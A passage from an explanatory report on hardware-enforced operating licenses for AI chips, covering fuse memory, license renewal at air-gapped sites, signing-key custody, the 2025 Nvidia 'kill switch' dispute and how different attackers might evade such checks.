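For a chip that runs continuously for five years, 100 spare bits allow one license about every 18 days. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of bits. Its last column shows how many times a regulator could refuse renewal during the 29-day run in the earlier example, where 100,000 chips perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This assumes that the owner starts with a fresh license and has none in store.

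| Spare fuse bits | Average length of a license over five years | Chances to refuse during a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 0 |
| 32 | 57 days | 0 |
| 100 | 18 days | 1 |
| 276 | 6.6 days | 4 |
| 1,825 | 1 day | 28 |

Even with 100 bits, the only chance to refuse comes when the run is 63% complete. Petrie's example license, which lasts 6.6 days, would need 276 bits. The problem is easy to solve in chips not yet built, because designers can include more memory. Petrie's 2025 paper estimates that 2,000 write-once bits would cover daily licenses for five years.

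Restarts make the shortage worse. In the 2024 design, switching the chip off cancels the rest of the current license, so every restart uses up another bit. Suppose an owner with 18-day licenses restarts the chip twice a month, at equal intervals. Each license then lasts about 15 days, and the 100 bits run out after 50 months instead of 60. If the two restarts fall on consecutive days, the chip needs three licenses a month and the bits last 33 months. A chip that restarts every week would use up all 100 bits in less than two years.

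Petrie suggests larger allowances to make up for the limited memory. These help a chip that runs without interruption, but not one that restarts often, because even a year-long license is lost when the power goes off. A chip that restarts twice a month uses at least 120 bits in five years, however large the allowance. Once the bits are used up, this design can't accept another license, so even an honest owner's chip has to stay idle while it still works.

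### Keeping the allowance through a power cut

The obvious remedy is to save the meter reading. O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to do this, each with a different weakness.

The chip could write every change in the count to flash memory, but this is impractical for a fast-moving count such as clock cycles, because flash is slow to write and wears out with use. Alternatively, the chip could keep the count in fast working memory, with a capacitor that stores a small electric charge. If the power failed, the capacitor would power the circuit just long enough to copy the count into flash. This would save an almost exact count but requires hardware that a firmware update can't add.

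Without a capacitor, the chip could save the reading, say, once an hour. An owner could then cut the power just before each save, and nearly an hour of work would go uncounted every time. To prevent this, the firmware can add a full hour to the recorded usage at each start. With two restarts a month, an honest owner would lose at most 24 hours of allowance a year. In the original design, an owner with 18-day licenses and evenly spaced restarts would lose about 73 days a year.

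O'Gara and colleagues also suggest burning fuses one by one as the count rises, but consider this practical only for rare events, such as loading a license. Fuses could record which licenses the chip had used, while rewritable memory held the balance of the current one.

The rewritable memory would need its own protection, because an owner who could restore an old copy of it could turn a license with one day left back into one with eighteen. O'Gara and colleagues propose letting only one trusted component read or write this memory. They add that standard flash might work inside a secure enclosure with a filtered power supply. The H100 has rewritable storage, which Gu and colleagues describe as a memory attached to the processor that holds its confidential-computing setting. But memory outside the processor is an obvious target for an owner with the right tools.

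On existing chips, it may be easier to do without the permanent record. The chip could generate a new request each time it starts and accept only a license issued in response to that request. The regulator would then have to reply after every restart, but the owner could restart the chip any number of times without using up fuses.

### Development time and the lack of a prototype

Petrie estimated in 2024 that development would take three to six months, but only roughly, because the details of AI chips aren't public. He thought the task was probably simpler than creating the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia built into some products in 2021. Those limits had to detect a particular kind of work, whereas a license check applies to all work.

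No public prototype has followed, and later papers remain tentative. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote only that such firmware "may be possible" for existing chips. That June, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* used almost the same words about licenses that rely on firmware updates and secure boot. Petrie's September 2025 paper covers circuits for future chips instead.

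This doesn't show that the estimates were wrong, because secure boot makes them hard for outsiders to test. An H100 rejects any firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, so a university team couldn't run its own license check on the chip. Petrie and Aarne expect that firmware changes would need substantial help from chip designers. They add that the help need not come from the main designer, because several manufacturers supply parts for each AI accelerator. Independent researchers could still build the check on an open processor and look for mistakes in its logic. But they would need Nvidia's help to find out how many spare fuse bits an H100 has, which limits how short its licenses could be.

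## Renewing licenses at a site without internet access

Some data centers are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Their owners may be protecting valuable models from thieves or hiding from the regulator. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) also gives military and industrial control systems as examples of air-gapped sites. Someone has to carry licenses into such a site, and how much information has to be carried out depends on whether the chip keeps a permanent record of the licenses it has used. If it does, the regulator can number licenses and issue them in advance; otherwise, the chip has to make a new request for each one.

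### The trip out and back

Petrie's 2024 paper outlines the route. With a few details filled in, it would look like this:

1. Staff at the site read the identity number of every chip and copy the list onto a memory stick.
2. They take the stick to a computer outside and send the list to the regulator by email or through a web portal.
3. The regulator checks that the owner is allowed to use those chips and signs the licenses.
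4. The chips' manufacturer puts the signed licenses on its servers, and the owner downloads them.
5. Staff carry the files into the site and load them, and each chip checks its own license.
6. The owner and the regulator both record which licenses went to which chips.

Petrie would have the manufacturer distribute licenses so that the regulator doesn't have to run servers. The manufacturer can't approve a license by mistake, because only the regulator has the signing key. Al Ramiah and colleagues also allow for delivery on physical media and manual renewal.

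A license takes up perhaps 100 bytes, most of it the signature, so four licenses for each of 100,000 chips come to only about 40 MB. The record in step 6 matters most when chips break. A replacement has a new identity number and needs its own licenses, and the regulator has to remove the old number from the list. Otherwise an owner could report a working chip as broken and keep renewing its licenses.

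### Numbered licenses

With numbered licenses, the owner has to send the chips' identities to the regulator only once, and could do so before installing the chips. The regulator can then issue a chip several licenses, such as numbers 12 to 15, without hearing from the site. The chip uses them in order and records each one in fuse memory.

If a restart wipes out the rest of the current license, the chip can load the next one from its reserve and resume work within minutes. After a site-wide power failure, all 100,000 chips can do this without anyone leaving the building. However, several power failures in quick succession would empty the reserve.

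The weak point is the chip's record of which licenses it has already used. An owner who finds a way to reset that record can load the same license repeatedly, and the regulator can't detect this because the chip sends it no data.

### Request-and-reply licenses

Petrie's 2024 paper describes a different method for chips without secure permanent memory, and Petrie's 2025 hardware design uses it as the main method. The chip generates a nonce, a random number used only once. Staff carry the nonce out, the regulator signs a license valid only for that nonce, and staff carry the license back. The chip checks that the nonce in the license matches its own, verifies the signature and adds the allowance. It generates a new nonce for the next renewal, so the old license can't be reused.

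This works without any record of past licenses because each nonce has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. Petrie imagines a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each (small circuits that check licenses separately), all renewing twice a day for five years. That makes about 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> old licenses, and the chance that a new nonce matches one from any of them is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>. The paper gives 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, apparently because of a multiplication error, but either chance is small enough to ignore.

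An owner can't stockpile these licenses, because each one responds to a challenge the chip has just issued. In the 2025 design, a valid license adds to whatever allowance is left, so an owner who applied early and often could still build up several weeks of allowance. However, the regulator would see every application and could refuse any that came too soon.

Restarts are the main problem, because the allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on and the chip needs another trip to renew its license. If the chip also loses its nonce when the power goes off, a license already on its way back becomes useless. Suppose each of 100,000 chips restarts twice a month and a round trip takes two days. About 6,600 chips would need a new license every day, and each chip would stand idle for four days a month, or 13% of the time. A power failure across the site would idle every chip for two days.

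Keeping part of the chip powered could preserve the allowance and the nonce. Baker and colleagues suggest continuous power as a way for chips to hold signed records without permanent memory, and O'Gara and colleagues propose an enclosed battery that would last through restarts and shipping. But a battery is new hardware, and request-and-reply was attractive for existing chips because it seemed to need none.

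### How long a halt order takes

Suppose that each license covers seven days of running time and that the site holds three in reserve. The regulator decides to cut the owner off just after the chips have loaded new licenses:

7 days on the current license + 3 × 7 days in reserve = 28 days of running time

A large owner could do a lot of computation in that time. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips needed 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so an owner who received the halt order on the first day could still complete 97% of the run.

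The 28-day allowance can last longer than 28 calendar days, because a chip uses none of it while switched off. If an owner ran the chips every other week, the allowance would last seven weeks.

Request-and-reply is much faster here. If the owner loads each new seven-day license a day before the old one runs out, the meter never shows more than eight days. If the chip restarts, it stops working sooner because it then needs a new license, which the regulator will no longer sign.

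### When the courier doesn't arrive

Shorter licenses and smaller reserves would make a halt order take effect sooner, but they would leave an honest owner less time to recover from a lost memory stick, a snowstorm or a computer failure at the regulator's office. The chip can't distinguish these problems from a refusal to renew, because in every case no license arrives.

With numbered licenses, the protection is easy to calculate:

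outage a site is sure to survive = longest time to stop − time between deliveries

The table applies this to a site that runs without interruption and receives one seven-day license per chip each week.

| Licenses in reserve | Longest time to stop | Share of the 10<sup>26</sup> run still possible | Outage the site is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 24% | None |
| 1 | 14 days | 48% | 7 days |
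| 3 | 28 days | 97% | 21 days |

Each extra day of protection against missed deliveries also means the chips take a day longer to stop when licenses are withheld. More frequent deliveries ease this tradeoff somewhat. A site that received a one-day license every day and kept six in reserve would stop within seven days and could keep running through a six-day interruption in deliveries. It would also need a daily courier and chips with enough fuse memory for daily licenses.

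With request-and-reply, the site has no reserve if a renewal is late. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends allowances long enough, on the order of days, to restore communication by another route, and names satellite links and the physical transport of storage devices as emergency routes. An air-gapped site already uses physical transport as its normal route, so its emergency plan would have to be a second courier or a second office that can sign. A satellite link could bring the file only as far as the site's gate. These measures don't help if the power fails while communication is down, because the chips then lose their allowance at once. Ansari raises the related, unsolved problem of what should happen when several parties must approve and one of them doesn't respond.

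Gomes proposes that chips that miss a check-in lose some of their capabilities instead of shutting down immediately. In the RAND version that Ansari describes, performance drops to 1% of normal, which would hardly help an honest owner. A milder penalty, such as half speed for two weeks, would be a real help, but it would give the same two weeks to an owner whom the regulator had deliberately cut off. A grace period therefore has the same effect as one more license held in reserve, and a regulator should count it as part of the time it takes to stop the chips.

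### Hoarding

The regulator knows about the reserve described so far, but an owner can also build a secret one by applying for licenses and not using them.

An owner with 100,000 chips could apply for weekly licenses for all of them but run only half. After a year, each idle chip would have 52 unused licenses. The licenses work only on those chips, but the owner still has the chips. If the regulator then stopped issuing licenses, the owner could run the idle half for another year. That is about 18 million chip-days, enough for six training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each.

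One remedy is the attested proof of use that Petrie proposed. If the regulator has issued licenses up to number 45 and the chip's signed report shows that the last one used was number 41, four remain unused. A regulator that allows only three unused licenses would wait before issuing another. If the chip can load licenses early, the report should also include the meter reading. Otherwise, an owner could load all four at once, and the report would show no unused licenses while the meter held a month's allowance.

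Baker and colleagues want reports of this kind to include a nonce so that nobody can pass off an old signature as a new one. This seems less important for counting licenses, because the number of the last license used can only rise, so an old report would make the owner's stock of unused licenses look larger than it is. They also describe a stricter arrangement in which chips periodically submit signed records and limit their own functions if confirmation of receipt doesn't arrive in time, so renewal and reporting would happen together.

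The other remedy is an expiry date. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a signed license with both a budget and an expiry date, where the device halts when it reaches either limit. If all the licenses at a site expire within 28 days of issue, the chips will halt within 28 calendar days once renewals stop, however often the owner switches them off.

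This works only if the chip has a trusted clock, such as the protected real-time clock described earlier. A slightly inaccurate clock would do little harm. If an owner managed to slow it by 10%, the 28 days would become 31, but if the owner managed to stop it, the licenses would never expire. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the clock's sensors could trigger a response to interference, such as deleting the private keys that licensing depends on.

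The regulator could not replace the clock by sending a signed date with each delivery, because a signed date proves only that the current date is no earlier. An owner who had hoarded licenses would not load the later deliveries, and the chip would continue to operate as if it were an earlier month.

Existing chips that lack a trusted clock have to rely on reports of use, and those reports have to leave the site. Numbered licenses require only transfers into the site if the regulator is willing to tolerate some hoarding of licenses, but not otherwise.

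### Why secure sites object to outward data

An owner with nothing to hide from the regulator may still have good reason to refuse to connect its chips to the internet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft rules for AI developers who want to protect their most valuable models from state-backed attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion. The models stay in enclaves inside an air-gapped network. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave is meant to prevent the theft of a model even if every other defense fails. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media.

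O'Gara and colleagues want licensing and similar mechanisms to accommodate air gaps where possible, because developers who merely fear a leak may speed up their work to stay ahead of anyone who would benefit from the leak.

Request-and-reply licenses require regular outward transfers. Petrie's 2025 paper puts the output at about 10 kB of nonces per chip, because each security block generates its own, and acknowledges that this may worry air-gapped data centers. For a large site:

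10 kB per chip × 100,000 chips = 1 GB per renewal

The requests would total 1.6 GB with exactly 1,000 blocks per chip, and 16 GB with 10,000 blocks, which the paper also considers. The reply is larger because a common type of signature takes up 64 bytes and a nonce takes up 16, so 1 GB of requests results in at least 4 GB of licenses.

A thief who controlled the entire channel could get 1 GB out with each renewal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB, so stealing it would take 500 days if the site renewed twice a day and 19 years if it renewed weekly. But some secrets are much smaller. A 256-bit encryption key fits into two nonces, and it might unlock one of the encrypted disks on which a model travels between facilities.

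### Limiting what can get out

The simplest precaution is for the site to allow out only a file in a fixed format, containing the expected number of nonces, each exactly 16 bytes long. This limits how much data can leave. An inspector can count the nonces but can't tell by examining the file whether they are actually stolen data, because well-encrypted data looks the same as good random numbers.

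The licensing scheme itself offers some protection. If malicious software on a server replaces a nonce with stolen data, the regulator signs a license for the wrong number, and the security block that made the original nonce gets no allowance. Replacing many nonces would stop chips from working, and the staff would notice. An attacker could instead add fake requests, claiming that a few chips had restarted, so the site should compare the number of requests with its own log of restarts.

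This doesn't help if someone rigged the chip's random number generator before delivery, because its nonces would contain secrets and still get valid licenses. Petrie lists preventing such leaks among the design's goals, but notes that the integrity of a random number generator can be difficult to verify.

One variant in Petrie's 2025 paper avoids randomness by building the nonce from the block's identity and a count of the licenses it has used. An inspector who knows both can predict every byte of the request, so nobody can hide stolen data in it. But the regulator can also predict the request, and could sign the license before receiving it. This makes the design equivalent to a numbered license, which needs permanent memory.

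Shrinking the request is more promising. If the firmware generated one nonce for the whole chip, as in the 2024 version, the nonces for 100,000 chips would total 1.6 MB instead of 1 GB. This matters where hardware limits how fast data can leave the site. At 100 kilobits a second, sending 1 GB takes 22 hours, while sending 1.6 MB takes about two minutes. The drawback is that each chip would then depend on a single check instead of thousands.

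Sites can also use a data diode, a network device that can physically send data only one way, for instance over a modified fiber-optic link. A firewall, by contrast, relies on software rules that an attacker might change. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) explains that if information can't leave a system, its secrets stay confidential even after an attacker has taken the system over.

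Numbered licenses suit this arrangement well because the files enter through an inward diode, which preserves the guarantee that no data leaves the site. Request-and-reply breaks that guarantee because the site has to add an outward path, either a second diode facing the other way or a person with a memory stick. An outward diode still keeps attackers from sending commands in through that path, but it doesn't stop secrets from leaving.

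Bringing data into the site also carries risks. Thiergart and colleagues require outside data to wait in an isolated staging area for automated screening and human review. They are mainly concerned with data that could corrupt or manipulate an AI model, which a 100-byte license is unlikely to do. But a badly formed file could exploit a bug in the software that loads it, so the site would want to check the format before admitting it. The time this takes has to come out of the reserve.

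An inspector can check the licenses listed in a usage report against the site's log of licenses loaded, but can't predict the signatures without the chips' private keys. At 64 bytes each, 100,000 signatures add up to 6.4 MB that the inspector can't account for. However, the site could send the reports once a month, on a schedule it chooses, and a late report wouldn't stop any chips until the reserve of licenses ran out.

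Numbered licenses with a small reserve and occasional reports therefore look like the better choice for a site that guards valuable models, provided the chip's record of used licenses is secure. Request-and-reply makes more sense if the regulator distrusts that record or needs to stop chips within days, as long as the owner can accept regular transfers of data out of the site and idle chips after restarts. The table compares the two methods for a site with 100,000 chips and seven-day licenses.

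| | Numbered licenses | Request-and-reply licenses |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip checks | The license number is higher than any it has used | The license matches the nonce it generated |
| Memory the chip needs | A permanent record that the owner can't reset | None that has to outlast a power cut |
| What leaves the site | Chip identities once, then reports of use if the regulator requires them | New nonces at every renewal and after every restart |
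| Outward data per renewal | None without reports; about 10 MB with them | 1.6 MB with one nonce per chip; about 1 GB in Petrie's 2025 design |
| After a restart | The chip loads the next license from its reserve | The chip waits for a round trip |
| Longest time to stop | 28 days of running time with three in reserve, and longer on the calendar if chips are off | About 8 days of running time if the owner renews a day early |
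| If deliveries stop | The reserve lasts at least 21 days if no chip restarts | Chips stop when the current allowance ends or the power fails |
| Hoarding | Possible without a trusted clock or reports of use | Limited to allowance on the meter, which the regulator can control |

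## Who signs the licenses and guards the keys

Offline licensing depends on two private keys. The manufacturer signs firmware with one, and the licensing authority signs licenses with the other. Anyone can deliver a license to a data center, but only someone with the authority's key can sign one, so an attacker who can't defeat the chip's protections may target that key instead.

### What each key controls

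In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware contains the authority's public key. Someone with the firmware key could therefore sign a version that contains a different public key or doesn't require a license, while someone with the license key can only grant or withhold use. Even if a government signs every license, the chipmaker still determines what its chips will accept.

Petrie's 2025 design for future chips removes this dependence by building the authority's public key into the circuit, where no firmware can change it. But this also means nobody can replace the key. If thieves copy the matching private key, the authority cannot make existing chips trust a new public key. In the 2024 design, the manufacturer could do that with an update.

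| | Firmware key | License key |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies it | The thief can sign firmware that has no license check | The thief can sign unlimited licenses for every chip that trusts the key |
| An insider misuses it | An employee hides a weakness in an official release | An official licenses a banned owner or cuts off an honest one |
| Every copy disappears | Chips keep running, but the manufacturer can't fix bugs or replace the license key | Chips stop as their allowances run out |

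A copied key is hard to notice because the original stays where it was. Usage reports might reveal the theft. If the regulator has issued licenses up to number 45 for a chip and the chip reports using number 60, someone has forged licenses. But an owner with forged licenses has little reason to send reports, so the regulator's first clue might be that the owner stops applying for licenses while the data center keeps drawing full power.

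Replacing a stolen license key requires new firmware, just as fixing a firmware bug does, and owners who exploit the stolen key won't install the update. A stolen firmware key poses the same problem. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists key revocation, a way to make a chip stop trusting a compromised key. But a revocation has no effect until it reaches the chip, and the owner may control the only way to deliver it.

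If the license key were destroyed, no new licenses could be signed, and everyone's chips would stop when their existing licenses ran out. A site with three weekly licenses in reserve would have at most 28 days of running time left. In the 2024 design, the manufacturer would have about that long to release firmware with a new public key and get owners to install it. If the public key were built into the circuit, it could not be replaced, and Petrie warns that losing every signing key would disable the chips permanently. A hostile state might prefer destroying the key to stealing it, since it could idle a rival's data centers without attacking them directly.

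### Protecting a single key

Valuable keys are usually kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs files internally and is built never to reveal the key. An official sends it a license, and it returns a signature. Petrie recommends certified modules for both storage and signing, along with strict physical access controls wherever a key is kept.

A hardware security module makes a key hard to copy, but it can't distinguish proper requests from improper ones. An intruder who takes over an official's account could have it sign 10,000 licenses overnight without copying the key. The regulator should compare the module's count of signatures with the number of licenses it approved. This would reveal the intrusion, but only after the intruder had taken the licenses.

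Backups of a signing key protect against its destruction, but each one is another target for thieves. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and that these events are independent. Keeping three copies in different cities instead of one reduces the chance of losing them all from 1% to one in a million, but raises the chance that a thief gets at least one from 1% to about 3%. Petrie wants the backups encrypted, so that a stolen copy is useless by itself. Someone then has to guard the password, preferably in a different place from the backups.

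Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit what one theft can unlock. If a million chips were divided among 20 keys, a thief with one key could license 50,000 chips, enough to complete the earlier example's run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days. To prevent any one batch from finishing such a run within a year, the authority would have to keep batches below about 7,900 chips, which would require roughly 130 keys. Separate keys would add little protection if the same staff kept them all in the same vault.

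If the public key is in the firmware, giving each batch of chips its own firmware would be risky. An owner with one batch's stolen key could load that batch's firmware onto every chip, because they would all accept the manufacturer's signature on it. A safer design would put all the public keys in one firmware release and have the firmware choose among them by the chip's permanent identity number.

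Guarding the private key doesn't help if an attacker can calculate it from the public key, which a powerful enough quantum computer might do. Petrie proposes using several signature methods on the same chip, including some that should resist quantum computers.

### Requiring two signatures out of three

Requiring more than one signer gives stronger protection. Petrie suggested in 2024 that several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two-thirds, might sign each license. In the simplest version, three bodies each hold a private key, and the chip stores all three public keys. It accepts a license with valid signatures from any two. The firmware must also check that the signatures come from different bodies, or a thief could sign twice with one stolen key.

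A thief then needs two keys. So does anyone who wants to stop renewals, because if one signer loses its key or refuses to sign, the other two can continue. In general, if a license needs *m* signatures from *n* signers:

keys needed to forge a license = *m*

signers needed to block a license = *n* − *m* + 1

The table assumes that each signer has a 1% yearly chance of having its key stolen and a separate 1% chance of becoming unable or unwilling to sign.

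| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge | Signers needed to block | Yearly chance of forgery | Yearly chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring two of three signers is the only arrangement here that improves on a single key in both respects, by a factor of more than 30. The real gain would be smaller if the signers weren't independent. If three regulators bought the same model of security module, one flaw could compromise all of them, and two allied governments might refuse to sign for the same reason.

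The arrangement also weakens if one signer's key is destroyed, because both of the others must then sign every license and either can block it. Restoring the third signer means giving the chips a new public key, which again involves the manufacturer and its firmware key.

Treating silence as consent would be an unsafe way to break a deadlock. If a chip accepted one signature when the other signers hadn't replied within a week, its owner could ask only the signer most likely to approve and then wait, because the chip can't check whether the others were asked.

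### Choosing the authority

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) argues that whoever holds the license signing key is the governing authority, regardless of the organization chart. The three main candidates to hold the key are the chipmaker, a national regulator and a group of governments.

The chipmaker would be the easiest licensor to set up, because it has the servers and engineers and can keep a record of each chip's public key. But Petrie thinks it probably shouldn't decide who gets a license, because it has a conflict of interest. Refusing a license could bring it bad publicity and might lose it a large customer. The chipmaker would also hold both keys, so one corrupt employee or one break-in might be enough to defeat the scheme.

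This is why Petrie limits the chipmaker to delivering licenses. That role gives it little power over owners, since a signed license works however it arrives. If the chipmaker refused to cooperate or its servers failed, the regulator could email owners the same file.

A national regulator has legal power over chip owners in its own country, where courts and legislators can hold it to account, but to owners abroad it is a foreign government. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even at home, a regulator with too much information about chips and too much power to restrict them could hinder legitimate business or infringe on personal freedoms. Ansari adds that leading AI companies might gain influence over the regulator and use it to suppress academic and open-source research.

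Requiring a group of governments to approve licenses jointly would keep any one of them from acting alone. According to Ansari, researchers have proposed requiring approval from all of a defined set of governments, or from a majority. But nobody has built a prototype of such a system, and he rates it as speculative. It is still unsettled how to choose the signatories and how much delay their approval would add. O'Gara and colleagues also list licensing by several parties as a subject for research.

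Sharing control of the licenses is not enough if one country still controls the firmware key. Suppose the United States, France and Japan each held a license key, but an American company signed the firmware. The US government could order the company to release a version that did not check for the French and Japanese signatures. The three governments could prevent this by having their public keys built into the circuit, as in Petrie's 2025 design, or by requiring several signatures on firmware as well, though requiring more signatures would slow down urgent security fixes.

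For chips that stay in one country, a national regulator that issues licenses through the chipmaker seems adequate. Exported chips are harder because the buyer may see the regulator itself as the threat.

### The "kill switch" dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over security risks in the H20, a less advanced AI chip that the company sold to China. It asked for explanations and proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature.

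Nvidia denied that its chips had any such function. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., made the company's case in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes him as a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers, create a single point of failure and damage trust in American technology. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

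American officials had given buyers some reason to worry, at least about tracking. That same week, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed discussions about software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Beijing then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China also wants to promote its own chips, so this is weak evidence of how many sales the fear of a shutdown alone would prevent.

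Nvidia has since become more open to tracking. The company privately told Representative Foster that it could meet the location requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act, but put nothing in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill would require location tracking but not a way to disable chips.

The fear extends beyond China. Sharma, in *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 column in an Indian newspaper, calls remote shutdown a new risk to national technological sovereignty. Sharma also notes that no widely documented case exists of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to disabling chips in the field over an export violation. Buyers are therefore worried about what could happen, and a license requirement would make remote shutdown much easier.

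### How far the replies go

Reber's post objected to controls that can disable a chip remotely, without the user's knowledge and consent. The owner knows about an operating license from the start, and the license needs no remote access, so there is no shutdown command for a hacker to send. A car that needs a new key from the government every week would be a closer comparison than the parking brake.

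That answers the worry about hijacked commands but not the one about a single point of failure. A hacker who destroyed the only license key would still stop every chip that trusted it, though more slowly. Backups and shared signing make this much less likely. Reber also listed hospital scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of Nvidia's processors. A rule limited to data-center AI chips would not affect most of this equipment, but a hospital that rented licensed chips from a cloud company could still lose access to them.

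Audits could address the suspicion of hidden functions. Ansari recounts that Petrie and several co-authors recommend open-source components for a design in which a separate processor enforces the rules, so that outsiders can inspect the logic. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips to check that the factory built what the auditors approved. A buyer's own experts could take part. They would find it harder to vouch for Nvidia's current chips, whose design is largely undocumented.

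Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. In Nvidia's account, the chip offered strong encryption but gave the government a back door through key escrow, in which someone else keeps the keys needed to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws, and the back door undermined users' confidence in the system.

The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair, because a license key can't decrypt anything. A thief with the key could run chips without permission but couldn't read their owners' data. Under both schemes, though, buyers must accept a product that gives a government lasting power over them, and trust that government to guard a very valuable secret. Clipper is a warning that buyers may refuse even when the engineers think the risks are manageable.

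Dependence on a foreign state is the hardest worry to answer. Buyers already depend on Nvidia's firmware key, since Nvidia could sign an update that stopped its chips from working. But a buyer who distrusts an update can decline to install it and keep using the chips. With operating licenses, the buyer needs a new license from the authority every few weeks. Export controls mostly affect what a country can buy next, but a refusal to renew would disable chips it has already bought.

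Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, because the ability to disable chips remotely would give one party leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Arms-control inspections are only a partial model, because the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with the consent of its member states but can't switch off their reactors.

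Giving the buyer's government a key could prevent the seller's government from stopping the chips alone. If the two governments and a neutral body each held one key, and a license needed two signatures, the buyer's government and the neutral body could sign without the seller's government. But the chips would still stop if the neutral body sided with the seller, and the buyer's government would have to steal only one more key to license its own chips indefinitely. In a scheme with hundreds of buyers, each could hold one of three keys only if different countries' chips trusted different sets of signers.

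The scheme exists to give an authority the power to refuse renewal, so no arrangement can remove that power, but rules can limit how the authority uses it. Chandra and colleagues recommend that a halt consist of a pause and a review with due process instead of an instant kill switch. The authority could do this by stating its reasons and continuing to issue short licenses while the owner appeals.

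This would suit a dispute about missing paperwork but not an emergency, because a 30-day appeal would give 100,000 chips time to complete the 29-day training run that the authority wanted to stop. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harms from their scheme. The authority would need an exception that let it stop renewals immediately, and a foreign buyer would have to trust it not to declare an emergency over a trade dispute.

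## How well the license check holds against someone who has the chip

A foreign buyer that distrusts the licensing authority can refuse to buy the chips, or buy them and attack the license check. Walls, guards and cameras normally keep attackers away from the machines in a data center, but they don't protect the license check from an attacker who owns the data center.

### Levels of attacker

In its January 2024 report, CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and finds that the defenses a chip needs depend on which it will face. An adversary here is anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including a company that only wants to avoid a regulation. A covert adversary wants to break the mechanism without being caught, while an open one doesn't mind being caught.

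Ansari sorts attackers by their resources into commercial companies, well-funded private groups in countries that leave them alone, and states with laboratories for taking chips apart. The table also separates covert attackers from open ones, because a state could be either.

| Attacker | What it could realistically try | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding fees or reporting rules | Exploiting firmware flaws or disguising its work | Employees may talk, and inspectors may find altered chips |
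| A well-funded private group | Physical attacks on selected chips | Limited equipment, and the need to stay hidden |
| A state acting covertly | Laboratory work by hundreds of specialists, and influence over suppliers | Inspections, leaks and foreign intelligence agencies |
| A state acting openly | The same methods, with thousands of specialists and its whole stock of chips | The cost and time each chip takes |

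Petrie and Aarne expect a company evading the license check to tell only a few trusted employees, since any of them could become a whistleblower. It would probably prefer exploiting a firmware flaw to physically tampering with chips, because it could later claim not to have known about the flaw. If it did alter chips, it would alter only as many as it could plausibly report as lost when inspectors came. But a company can sometimes keep a secret among more people. Dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the changes that let its cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

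A simple rule describes when a covert attacker will give up. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes it from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

cheating does not pay if chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose bypassing the license check would earn a company $100 million and getting caught would cost it $2 billion. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $200 million, so the company is better off not cheating. With a 4% chance, the expected loss is $80 million, which is less than the company would gain by cheating.

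The rule doesn't restrain an open attacker, who has already accepted the consequences of being caught. Such an attacker can also keep trying and learn something from each failure. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of discovery, a covert attacker has a 64% chance of being caught within 20 attempts.

### Why a firmware license is unlikely to stop a state

A license check in firmware relies on protections already on the chip, which Nvidia designed for owners who cooperate. They serve cloud computing, where many customers share the machines and the owner also wants genuine firmware. According to the January 2024 RAND report, which Ansari quotes, the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack." Petrie acknowledged in 2024 that the firmware design would be vulnerable to such attacks without hardware changes. Even secure boot, which the whole design depends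 on, can fail under physical interference if the chip lacks the right defenses.

A state can also afford to destroy chips to learn how they work. If an AI chip costs $25,000, destroying 200 of them costs $5 million. Rohlf (2024), in a skeptical essay on hardware governance, expects that physical defenses will usually not stop a state that can acquire many devices. He also expects such a state to extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and to target the source code and the computers of the engineers who wrote it. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of technical experts working on an open attack.

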